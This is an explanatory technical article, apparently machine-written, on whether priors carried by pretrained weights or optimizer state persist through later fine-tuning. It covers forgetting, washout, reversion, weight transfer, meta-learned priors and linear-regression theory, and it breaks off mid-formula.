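# Whether priors carried by pretrained weights survive later fine-tuning

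## What it means for a prior in the weights to persist

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, starting either from random values or from the weights that earlier training produced. In the second case, the earlier training influences which of many possible solutions the network reaches next. Researchers call that influence a prior, after the statistical term for what someone believes before seeing the data. Large language models typically go through several rounds of training on different material, so their developers have reason to ask how much of an early round's effect remains at the end. The effect can remain in at least five different senses, and each needs its own measurement.

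### From random weights to an assistant

Take an invented language model that will end up as a coding assistant and that picks up some Welsh on the way. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is a number for how wrong those probabilities are. Language models usually use the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out how the loss $L$ would change if a given weight $w$ rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

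$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

A network's initialisation is the set of weights it has when a given stage of training begins. Pretraining, the long first stage on general data, starts from random weights, when the model's predictions are useless, and trains the example model on an enormous amount of web text, some of it Welsh. Midtraining continues on selected documents, here mostly code. Post-training then shapes the assistant's behaviour. One common method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs, such as answers that programmers wrote. Another is on-policy reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own programs, an automatic check scores them, and the update makes the rewarded ones more likely. Fine-tuning means any further training of an already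 trained network on different data or a different objective.

Real developers follow much the same sequence. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open-source language models, each stage starts from the checkpoint, or saved weights, of the previous stage. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the chain as a nested expression, $M_{\mathrm{post}}[M_{\mathrm{mid}}[M_{\mathrm{pre}}[M_{\mathrm{rand}}]]]$, with the random network innermost. The stages can overlap. The K2-Horizon developers add agentic data, which prepares a model for long tasks with many actions, as soon as they begin to extend the length of text the model can handle, well before post-training. A survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), describes a midtraining phase of 20 billion tokens that mixed pretraining data with SFT data. What counts as the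 prior therefore depends on the stage under study. In the example model, the prior is in the SFT checkpoint for RL and in the midtrained checkpoint for SFT.

### Starting weights as a prior

New data rarely determines by itself what a network learns, because many settings of the weights can fit a hundred examples equally well and still give different predictions for the next one. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses "inductive bias" for the factors other than the data that influence the solution a network finds, including its initial weights and its architecture (the fixed plan of how the network's parts connect). A network's prior is therefore the solutions it favours before training on the new data, owing to its architecture and starting weights. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a network with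 specially prepared starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture without them needed roughly 20,000.

Bayesian statistics has a more explicit kind of prior: a probability distribution $p(w)$ over all possible weights, written down before the data $D$ comes in. Finding the most probable weights then means minimising

$$-\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

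Training with an explicit prior minimises the sum of the ordinary loss and a penalty on weights that the prior makes improbable. The penalty applies throughout training. Pretrained weights add no such term. They set where gradient descent starts, but the loss is the same function as for a randomly initialised network. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022) adds the term by summarising the result of pretraining as a distribution over weights and using it to reshape the loss on the new task. This performed better than ordinary transfer, which relies on the initialisation alone, so the two kinds of prior are evidently not interchangeable.

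Random starting weights do have a ready Bayesian reading, because they come from a known distribution, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) simply reinterprets that distribution as the prior. A pretrained checkpoint is a single point. There is one well-understood case, though, in which a single starting point and a written-down prior give identical answers. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, show that in linear regression, $k$ steps of gradient descent from starting weights $\theta$ land exactly where a Bayesian calculation would with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior centred on $\theta$. With one weight the algebra is short. If the loss is a parabola with its minimum at $w^*$ and curvature $\lambda$, every step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by $(1-\alpha\lambda)$, so

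$$w_k - w^* = (1-\alpha\lambda)^k(\theta - w^*)$$

and the matching prior has variance $Q = \frac{(1-\alpha\lambda)^{-k} - 1}{\lambda}$. With $\alpha\lambda = 0.1$, about 35% of the original distance remains after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. The equivalent prior gets wider with every step, and a very wide prior constrains almost nothing. Here the starting weights behave like a prior for as long as training is short.

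Researchers dispute how far this carries over to real networks. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used many small learning problems to set a network's starting weights. They drew the problems from a Bayesian model that gave simple rules higher probability, and concluded that they had distilled the model's prior into the network. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, reply that a prior is a distribution over hypotheses, while starting weights are a single hypothesis. They add that the linear-regression result rests on assumptions this network does not meet.

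McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each new artificial language for 6 to 15 epochs (passes through the data), with as few as 10 example strings. Well and colleagues also extended this training to 55 epochs. The loss on the training strings kept falling while the loss on a large test set rose, most clearly where few of the test strings had appeared in training. A Bayesian learner normally resists this kind of overfitting, so the result counts against the strong claim that the network had become Bayesian. It does not settle whether the starting weights still mattered at epoch 55, because that would require a comparison with a second network trained in the same way from different starting weights.

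### Catastrophic forgetting and suppression

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in performance on earlier data or tasks caused by training on new ones. Researchers measure it by comparing the loss, or a test score, on the old material before and after the new training.

Catastrophic forgetting became widely known through a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit addition facts that involve a one until it knew them all, and then on the 17 that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. In an older experiment, people who learned to pair nonsense syllables with one set of adjectives and then with another forgot the first set only gradually.

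Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in networks that studied items one after another. The networks also did not get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as learning went on, and in some cases they got worse. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one with memories learned in advance, but none solved the problems.

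French attributes the forgetting to all the facts sharing a single set of weights. Learning the ones moves the network to one point in weight space. Learning the twos then moves it to another, and the second loss does not penalise a point that is useless for the ones. The same sharing lets networks generalise to inputs they have never seen, so engineers cannot simply remove it.

The persistence of a prior is one side of the trade-off between stability, the capacity to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the capacity to acquire new knowledge. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) puts catastrophic forgetting at one extreme and entrenchment, in which early learning interferes with later learning, at the other. It describes a mechanism for entrenchment in older networks, whose units pass their output through an S-shaped curve. Each weight change is proportional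 to the slope of that curve. When a unit's output is close to 0 or 1, the curve is nearly flat, so even a large error hardly changes the weights. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope removed the advantage of early-learned items in the paper's simulations, although another group had found that the advantage survived a similar change.

Current work on networks that learn tasks in sequence measures both stability and plasticity. *Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning* defines the forgetting of an old task as its best earlier score minus its present one. Stability is one minus the average forgetting over the old tasks, and plasticity is the score on the new task divided by the number of epochs needed to reach it. A model whose only old task fell from 0.9 to 0.6 has a stability of 0.7. Averages can hide losses, however. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting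 in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count the individual questions that a model answered correctly before post-training and wrongly afterwards, because they argue that learning one fact does not make up for losing another.

Fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour, so that it stops appearing although the weights still hold what the model needs to produce it. Even a score of zero on the old material therefore does not prove that the weights have lost it. Researchers can test for suppression by comparing how fast the model relearns the old material with how fast it learns something equally hard and entirely new.

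Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied this test to the arithmetic network. After 40 epochs on the ones and 40 on the twos, it answered 12.5% of the ones correctly. They then trained it on the ones again, mixed with threes it had never seen, and after three epochs it answered 86.3% of the ones correctly. This jump alone doesn't show that the network had retained anything about the ones, because it did about as well on the threes over the first five epochs. Over 25 epochs, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, while a control network that learned both sets from the start showed no significant difference, so some knowledge of the ones had survived.

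French notes that later work found forgetting that was not shallow in this way, so the test has to be run for each case. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a workshop report by French, describes an early result about pretrained weights. Hetherington first trained networks on a large body of items of the same type as the later ones, and interference between the later items, measured by relearning time, almost disappeared. The ambiguity remains for language models, where Harmon and colleagues caution that a newly wrong answer may mean only that the question no longer elicits knowledge the model still has.

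### Washout and baseline catch-up

Washout has occurred when the final model no longer depends measurably on which starting weights it was given. Testing for it requires comparing two models, whereas before-and-after scores follow only one. Researchers prepare two versions of a model, or arms, that differ in their starting weights, put both through identical later training, and compare the results. If the difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same arm, the starting point has washed out on that measure.

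*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares two versions of one model, each midtrained on 100 billion tokens and then given the same SFT. One version also learned to predict the responses of software tools during midtraining, while the other's loss left those responses out. After SFT, the first version still scored about 10 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. That amount of SFT did not remove the effect of the midtraining difference, though a longer run might have.

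Baseline catch-up is easy to mistake for washout, in which fine-tuning erases the prior. In catch-up, the pretrained model loses its lead because a model without the prior learns the same thing, but the pretrained model may still use the structure it inherited. Detecting catch-up requires comparing the pretrained model with one trained from scratch at several points during training, because a comparison made only at the end would miss the earlier lead.

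Bencomo and colleagues measured how far networks with random starting weights could catch up with prepared ones through further training. The networks had to learn a rule that sorts 16 possible objects by features such as colour and shape, from 5, 10 or 15 labelled examples. The prepared networks took a single training step. For the simplest architecture, working from images with 15 examples, that step gave 96% accuracy, against 49% for a random start after one step, 62% after 10 and 86% after 200. With only 5 examples, the prepared network reached 82% and the random start reached 64% after 200 steps. The final lead was about 10 points with 15 examples, which nearly determined the rule, and 19 with 5 examples, which left much of it open. The lead never closed entirely, and by 200 steps the random-start networks had converged or begun to overfit. Part of the lead may not come from the starting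 weights, because the preparation also tuned a separate learning rate for each weight.

The example model shows how these outcomes can differ. The scores below are invented and use a scale of 0 to 100. One arm starts from pretrained weights and the other from random ones, and both then receive the same training on code.

| Point in training | Welsh, pretrained start | Welsh, random start | Coding, pretrained start | Coding, random start |
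|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training on code | 80 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| After a short run | 55 | 0 | 70 | 45 |
| After a long run | 40 | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The pretrained arm loses half of its Welsh, which is forgetting by any reasonable threshold. But the two arms still finish 40 points apart on Welsh, so there has been no washout. On coding, the pretrained arm's lead shrinks from 30 points to 25 and then to zero because the other arm catches up. The pretrained arm's own coding score rises throughout, so it has not forgotten any coding. An experimenter who tested only coding would have concluded that the two final models were equivalent. Equal scores also cannot show whether the pretrained arm still relies on structure it inherited.

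### Reversion

A model can also move backwards. Reversion means that further training takes a model back towards the behaviour it had before its most recent training stage. Detecting it requires three checkpoints: one from before the stage in question, one from after it, and one from after the further training. The measurement is the distance between each later model's outputs and those of the earliest. A common choice is the KL divergence, which for output probabilities $P$ and $Q$ is

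$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate.

Suppose that before SFT the example model answers 80% of Welsh questions in Welsh and the rest in English. SFT on English answers cuts the Welsh share to 10%. After further training on mathematics problems that contain no Welsh, the share rises to 50%. Counting only the choice of language, the divergence from the original model is 1.15 after SFT and 0.22 after the mathematics training, so the model has moved most of the way back.

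It matters that the last stage contains no Welsh, because otherwise the model could have relearned the habit there. But a model that had become erratic in its choice of language would also land near 50%, so a smaller distance does not prove that the old behaviour has returned from the weights. To separate the two explanations, a second arm can put a model that always answered Welsh questions in English through the same later training. If its Welsh share also climbs, the first model's earlier behaviour was not the cause.

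## How a prior is trained into weights and moved to a new model

### Copying weights

The simplest way to transfer a prior is to copy every weight of a trained network into another network with the same architecture. The new model gives exactly the same outputs as the old one until its first update, so it starts with the whole prior. Language models move from one training stage to the next this way. Copying only the weights leaves out the running averages that most training algorithms keep and the position in the learning-rate schedule. These can affect later training, though they don't change the new model's initial outputs.

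A language model holds a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it can read, and its output layer computes a score for each token it can produce. If a new task uses a different vocabulary, the old embeddings and output layer may not fit it. Developers can then start both from random weights and keep the layers in between, called the body. McCoy and Griffiths did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. Their network had trained on artificial languages with at most 10 symbols and then had to learn English with a vocabulary of 17,096. The body keeps its ways of combining symbols, but these aren't connected to particular English words until the new embeddings have had some training.

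A smaller model can start from some of a larger model's trained layers. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) initialized a smaller version of the language model BERT with every second layer of the original. They then trained it partly to match BERT's output probabilities, a method called knowledge distillation. The smaller model was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, and kept 97% of its performance on language understanding. The 97% reflects both the copied layers and the distillation, so it doesn't show how much the copying contributed.

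Later work tested whether copied layers remain compatible with the originals after distillation. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) describes a method in which developers divide a large model's layers into consecutive blocks, then build a small model from the first layer of each block, plus the embeddings and output layer. After distillation, they replace some of the small model's layers with the original blocks, without further training. *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation* (2025) found that performance rose smoothly with the number of replaced layers if the small model had started from every second or third layer, but not from every fourth or fifth. The distillation included a loss that pushed each layer's output towards that of the matching block, so the result doesn't show that copied layers stay compatible without that loss.

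### Growing a larger network

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) showed how to move a trained network into a wider or deeper one that computes the same function. It widens a layer by duplicating a unit with its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights between the copies. A unit that feeds the next layer through a weight of 0.6 becomes two units with weights of 0.3 each, so the next layer receives the same total. Exact duplicates would receive identical gradients and never diverge, so developers usually add a little random noise. *Net2Net* deepens a network by inserting a layer that passes its input on unchanged. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) still uses *Net2Net*'s widening method as its main baseline, because it beat the other widening methods in a large benchmark.

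Many developers of large models use a cruder method, stacking. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a 14-layer model, trained from random weights, that its developers doubled to 28 layers by placing one copy on top of another. The upper copy's first layer then receives the lower copy's output instead of embeddings, so the function changes. In the developers' experiments, the loss of stacked models rose at first, then fell faster than the loss of randomly initialised models and ended lower. A transfer can therefore disturb the function and still carry a useful prior. According to *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), duplicating layers does more damage in older transformers such as BERT, which rescale the signal after adding each layer's output, than in models that rescale each layer's input.

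*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) adds that the gains from reuse level off when the base model has already trained for very long. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) notes that developers of public models restack trained layers and turn ordinary models into mixtures of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each token, but that their reports seldom explain how. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how much growth contributed to current models.

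### Inductive bias distillation

Copying weights transfers whatever prior earlier training produced. Developers can also create a particular prior, for instance by training on synthetic documents to instil a disposition, training on formal languages before ordinary text, or grafting in a single circuit from another model. Inductive bias distillation, McCoy and Griffiths's method, starts with a prior written as a Bayesian model.

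McCoy and Griffiths's prior covers formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an abstract rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A probabilistic grammar builds the rules from a few basic operations, including joining, choosing, repeating and keeping two parts of a string synchronized, and rules with fewer operations are more probable. McCoy and Griffiths drew 25,000 languages from this distribution and used them as training tasks for meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that let a network learn each task quickly.

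Meta-learning has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a temporary copy of the network trains in the ordinary way on strings from one language, and the program then measures its loss on other strings from the same language. The outer loop uses that test loss to adjust the original starting weights $\theta$, so that a fresh copy would do better after the same training. It then discards the temporary copy and goes on to the next language. With one inner step per task, the outer loop minimises

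$$\sum_i L_i^{\mathrm{test}}\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\mathrm{train}}(\theta)\right)$$

Pretraining on the same tasks would minimise the sum of $L_i(\theta)$, which is the loss before any adaptation.

A network with a single weight $w$ shows the difference between pretraining and meta-learning. Let task A have the loss $\frac{1}{2}w^2$ and task B the loss $\frac{1}{8}(w-10)^2$, let the step size $\alpha$ be 0.8, and use the same loss for training and testing. Pretraining settles at $w = 2$, where the two losses add up to 10. Meta-learning settles at $w = 8$, where they add up to 32.5. But after one training step on each task, the total is 5.2 from the pretrained start and 1.6 from the meta-learned one. One step covers 80% of the distance to A's minimum but only 20% of the distance to B's, so starting near B's minimum gives a lower total loss after the step.

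In McCoy and Griffiths's version, the inner loop ran for 1 to 20 batches of ten strings, with a test after every batch. They found that ordinary pretraining on all 25,000 languages pooled together worked substantially worse. Their network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. They had less success with transformers, the architecture behind most current language models.

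They tested the prepared network on 56 formal languages that the meta-learning had not used, with between 1 and 10,000 training strings for each. It learned from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner that Yang and Piantadosi had built for these languages. An ordinary network with the same architecture needed about 10 times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach a given score. The prepared network took at most 2.5 minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

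In the last step, McCoy and Griffiths trained both kinds of network on real data, an English corpus of 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. They tuned the training settings separately for each kind and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better).

| Hidden units per layer | Share of the English corpus | Perplexity, ordinary network | Perplexity, prepared network |
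|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 1/32 | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| 1,024 | all | 19.75 | 19.67 |

The advantage falls from 11% in the first row, the largest gain in the experiment, to 0.4% in the last, but it doesn't always shrink as data grows. Across all sizes, the preparation helped most when small networks had little data or large networks had a lot. McCoy and Griffiths conjecture that a network needs a certain amount of English to redirect a bias it acquired on ten-symbol languages, and that a larger network needs more because it has more weights to adjust.

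The two networks also differed in ways that their nearly equal perplexity on the full corpus did not show. The prepared network was more accurate on most of 12 tests of recursion, which used sentences such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". It also tended more strongly to predict a sentence it had just read. Both effects match operations in the original prior, which included repeating and synchronizing parts of a string. The networks differed little on grammar tests less connected to the prior. On one set of plausible sentences, with the recursion items excluded, the prepared network's accuracy was 73.3% and the ordinary one's was 73.2%.

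### What the prepared weights contain

It is less clear that the network acquired the simplicity prior itself. Well and colleagues object to the score used for the formal languages because it considers only the 25 most probable strings. They trained the network on strings of A's followed by an equal number of B's. With 1,000 training strings, none with more than 16 A's, the network earned a perfect score but predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 A's. With 100,000 strings, the limit was 45. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule, which works for any number of A's. The network went well beyond its longest training examples, so it had learned something like counting, but not the rule that the prior favours.

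Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether meta-training gives a network a simplicity prior. They meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 formal languages, sampling mostly simple grammars in some runs and more complex ones in others. If the networks acquired the prior of their training tasks, the runs that favoured complexity should have generalised worse, but there was no significant difference. Meta-training on one language could help as much as meta-training on all 5,000 if that language required a useful mechanism such as counting. Languages that required no such mechanism gave no consistent benefit. Meta-training also did not help GRUs, a related type of network that cannot learn to count in the same way.

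Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training puts reusable mechanisms into the weights, where later training can easily find them. The evidence is indirect because they didn't look inside the networks for a counter, but the single-language result is hard to explain if meta-training transfers a distribution over languages. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, do learn a distribution explicitly. They use a collection of datasets to learn a prior over all of a network's weights, rather than a single starting point.

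Distillation has also reproduced human judgements in a non-linguistic task. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) sampled 10,000 concepts from a Bayesian model that favours short logical rules, such as "feature 3 is present and feature 2 is absent". They meta-trained a network on these concepts, then gave it a problem that people had faced in an earlier experiment. The network saw nine of 16 possible objects with labels, then classified all 16. The $R^2$ between its answers and people's was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear match, compared with 0.98 for the Bayesian model.

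An ordinary network, starting from random weights, scored zero. It gave every object the same 0.52 probability of belonging to the first category, which suggests it had barely started to learn in the training allowed. The result is good evidence that the prepared weights encode a human-like bias, but it doesn't show much about what this network would learn with longer training.

### Architecture and starting weights

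Bencomo and colleagues gave networks with random starting weights that longer training, and asked whether a network's architecture or its starting weights matter more. They meta-trained 430 networks of four types: fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image), LSTMs and transformers. In the concept-learning task, architecture clearly affected how well networks learned from random weights. With five examples, the accuracy of these networks after 200 steps ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects were shown as images or bit strings. The meta-trained networks ranged from 82% to 86%, and with 15 examples they were all within one percentage point of 96%.

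The networks also had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters from five examples of each, in alphabets they had never seen. Guessing gives 5%.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Prepared on all 30 training alphabets | Prepared on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
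| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

Good starting weights moved the transformer from near the bottom of the ranking to just behind the convolutional network. When those weights were trained only on ancient alphabets, the transformer kept most of that gain, but the convolutional network was again far ahead. The number of alphabets can't explain the drop, since training the weights on five European alphabets worked as well for the transformer as training them on all 30. So starting weights can substitute for a suitable architecture as long as the new tasks resemble the tasks used to train the weights.

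Beyond that range, an inherited prior can do harm. In another task, the networks had to learn from noisy examples the remainder when a number from 0 to 99 is divided by a fixed divisor. Bencomo and colleagues prepared them on divisors up to 20 and tested them on divisors from 21 to 40. Every prepared network had a mean squared error above 50 on the new divisors, compared with less than 0.5 on familiar ones. The error stayed above 50 even when the examples covered all 100 numbers, which left the networks almost nothing to infer.

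With those 100 examples, randomly initialized networks did better in every architecture than prepared networks did after one training step. For the LSTM that read numbers as bits, the error was 38 from a random start and 113 from a prepared one. A prepared LSTM given 20 examples fitted curves that looked like the divisors from its preparation. Here a prior outlasted data that contradicted it, though more training steps might have corrected the prepared networks.

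### What the optimiser carries

Developers train most large language models with the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW. For every weight, these algorithms store a running average of recent gradients, $m$, and a running average of their squares, $v$, called the first and second moments. In simplified form, each update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first moment sets the direction of the step, and the second shortens it for weights whose gradients have been large. As *LLMTailor* (2026) points out, the moments take up twice as much room as the weights. Developers commonly import a checkpoint without them and start the optimiser afresh. There are exceptions: *UpLoop* (2026) grows a model by duplicating layers together with their moments.

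A restart can change later learning even when the model's outputs are the same. In an experiment reported in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), researchers rewrote a transformer's weights without changing the function they compute, then continued training. With a fresh optimiser, the rewritten model ended up 0.277 points of perplexity worse than an unedited copy. When the researchers kept the optimiser's moments and converted them to match the new weights, the gap was 0.058. Growth methods in the style of Net2Net also preserve the function, but that doesn't guarantee that the larger network will learn as the old one would have.

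Keeping the moments is not always worthwhile. According to LLMTailor, resuming without them can cause loss spikes. In *MISA* (2025), which trains a few layers at a time, saving the moments of inactive layers made no significant difference to fine-tuning loss but made pretraining worse.

The moments can also hold a trace of particular training data. *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions* (2026) estimates that after $k$ steps, the first moment retains approximately a fraction $(1-\beta_1)\beta_1^{k-1}$ of a change in one gradient. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, that is 10% after one step and 0.9% after 24. But as the trace fades, each update writes some of it into the weights.

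Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, isolated the optimizer-state route. One copy of a small language model was trained on number sequences from a teacher model with a bias towards owls, and a control copy was trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Earlier research had found that students can pick up such a preference from data that never mentions it. Xu then copied only the optimizer's first moment from the first student into the control. This didn't change the control's outputs, but as it trained further on data from neither teacher, its weights and internal activations diverged from those of an untouched control. Copying the first moment alone didn't reproduce the whole difference between the students, but copying it together with the weights almost did.

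The effect on behaviour depended on the training that followed. Xu continued training both students in three different ways and measured the log-likelihood of owl-related answers relative to alternatives. The average difference between the students was −0.658 in one continuation, 0.008 in another and 0.658 in the third. Xu had designed these continuations around the measurement, so the sizes of the differences aren't typical of normal training. Still, among 42 continuations on randomly ordered ordinary data, the difference was positive in 29 and negative in 13. These runs lasted eight updates, and the largest model in the study had 1.1 billion weights, so it remains open how much of the effect survives a full post-training run.

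*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) instead traces the influence to Adam's second moments. It compares checkpoints that had reached similar specialisation through different training histories. Swapping their first moments hardly changed how they adapted over the next ten updates, but swapping their second moments reversed the difference between them. Restarting Adam nearly removed the difference. This result is compatible with the earlier one, since a push in a particular direction should show up in the first moment and a history of large or small gradients in the second.

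*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combines weights from separate runs of small networks. The main effects held whether the optimiser's moments were reset or taken from either run, so the weights were the main carrier in these experiments. An experimenter who wants to attribute a lasting difference to the starting weights should therefore restart the optimiser in both arms. This rules out carried-over moments as an explanation, but not the effects they had already had on the weights.

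## What theory predicts about which parts of a prior survive

### The closest solution

In linear regression, a model's output is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many weight settings usually fit the examples exactly. Gradient descent ends at the one closest to the starting weights, so in this simple case theory predicts exactly which parts of the prior survive.

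Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, show why in a few lines. Let the rows of the matrix $X$ hold the new inputs and let $y$ hold their targets. With squared error as the loss, one step of gradient descent is

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha X^{\top}(Xw - y)$$

The vector $Xw - y$ contains the current errors, and multiplying it by $X^{\top}$ gives a weighted sum of the new inputs, so the weights can move only in directions that those inputs span. Any component of the weights at right angles to all the new inputs keeps its starting value, however long training lasts.

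Suppose earlier training left a linear model with weights (2, 0), and one new example has the input (1, 1) and the target 4. The model initially outputs 2, and because the two inputs are equal, every update changes both weights by the same amount. Training ends at (3, 1), which gives the correct output. The weights (4, 0) and (2, 2) would also give 4, but they are farther from the start. If the earlier data included the input (0, 1) with target 0, the model's output for that input has changed from 0 to 1, although (4, 0) would have fit both examples. If the new input had been (1, 0) instead, the second weight would not have changed, and the output for (0, 1) would still be 0.

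A prior survives along a direction in weight space, which need not correspond to a single weight. Training on (1, 1) changed both weights, but the difference between them is still 2. A second arm that started from (0, 0) would end at (2, 2). Both arms answer 4 on (1, 1), so the starting point no longer affects that answer. On (0, 1), however, the first arm answers 1 and the second answers 2, and further training on the (1, 1) example will never remove that difference.

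Real data also barely varies along some directions. Along each main direction of the data, the distance to the minimum is multiplied by $(1-\alpha\lambda)$ at each step, as in the one-weight case, and $\lambda$ is larger where the new inputs vary more. Where $\alpha\lambda$ is only 0.001, 95% of the distance remains after 50 steps, compared with 0.5% where it is 0.1. A short fine-tuning run can therefore preserve much that a longer run on the same data would overwrite.

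*Representation Transfer Learning via Multiple Pre-trained models for Linear Regression* (Singh and Diggavi, 2023) applies the closest-solution result to fine-tuning on few examples. It combines several pretrained linear models into one starting point, then trains all the weights on the target task. Under certain conditions on the data, this method needs far fewer examples than the model has weights. But the pretrained models have to be roughly right for the new task, because any error in a direction that the new examples don't cover stays in the final model.

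For nonlinear networks, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove only an approximate version. It assumes that, throughout a neighbourhood of the starting weights, the strength of the outputs' response to small weight changes stays between two limits, $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, and that the response doesn't change too much. Gradient descent then fits the data and ends at most $4s_{\max}/s_{\min}$ times as far from the start as the nearest solution. This is a weak guarantee if $s_{\max}$ is 10 times $s_{\min}$, because it allows 40 times the minimum distance. Adding examples pushes the limits apart and enlarges the neighbourhood in which they must hold, so the result suits small fine-tuning sets best.

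### Weight decay and the Bayesian average

Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by one minus the product of the learning rate and a decay setting, and *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical setting for language models. With that setting and a learning rate of 0.001, the weights shrink by 0.01% per step. A component that gets no gradient from the new data then keeps 90% of its value after 1,000 steps, 37% after 10,000 and 0.7% after 50,000. With a learning rate of 0.00001, it would still keep 99% after 10,000 steps.

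*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) describes the weights that AdamW produces as a moving average of past updates, in which older updates fade exponentially. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) includes the initial weights in the average and shows that their share, like that of old updates, decays to zero. The initial weights can still have a substantial influence when their share is small, because they also affected every later gradient. If an old feature is still useful for the new data, the gradients also replace what decay removes. Experiments on optimiser settings are needed to show how much weight decay matters in practice.

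In a Bayesian average, by contrast, the prior's influence depends on how much evidence is behind it relative to the new data. Suppose a prior estimate of 0.8 is worth 100 observations, and 900 new observations average 0.3. The prior gets 100/1,000, or 10%, of the weight, and the new estimate is 0.35. After only 100 new observations, the prior would still have had half the weight. Gradient descent does not track how much evidence produced a network's weights. In the example above, a single new observation completely determined the sum of the two weights, and would have done so whether (2, 0) came from ten earlier examples or ten million.

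The table shows how much of the starting value remains in each case.

| Rule | Component that the new data determines | Component that the new data never touches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient descent, run until it fits | 0% | 100% |
| The same with 0.01% decay per step, after 10,000 steps | about 0% | 37% |
| Bayesian average, prior worth 100 observations, after 900 new ones | 10% | 100% |

The last entry assumes that the two components are independent under the Bayesian prior. Only weight decay gradually shrinks a component that the new data provide no evidence about.

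### Overlap and repetition in linear models

In the two-weight example, the model forgot when the old and new inputs were at an angle of 45 degrees, but not when they were at 90. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out the general rule for tasks that a single set of weights could solve together. The model trains on each task until it fits perfectly, then trains on the next without the earlier data. With two tasks, it avoids forgetting for every possible set of targets only if all the angles between the tasks' input directions are 0 or 90 degrees. At 0 degrees the two tasks require the same weights along the shared direction, and at 90 degrees training on the new task doesn't change the model's predictions on the old one.

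Repeating the tasks changes which angles are worst. For a single angle $\theta$, after $k$ rounds of training that alternate between two tasks, the largest possible forgetting is

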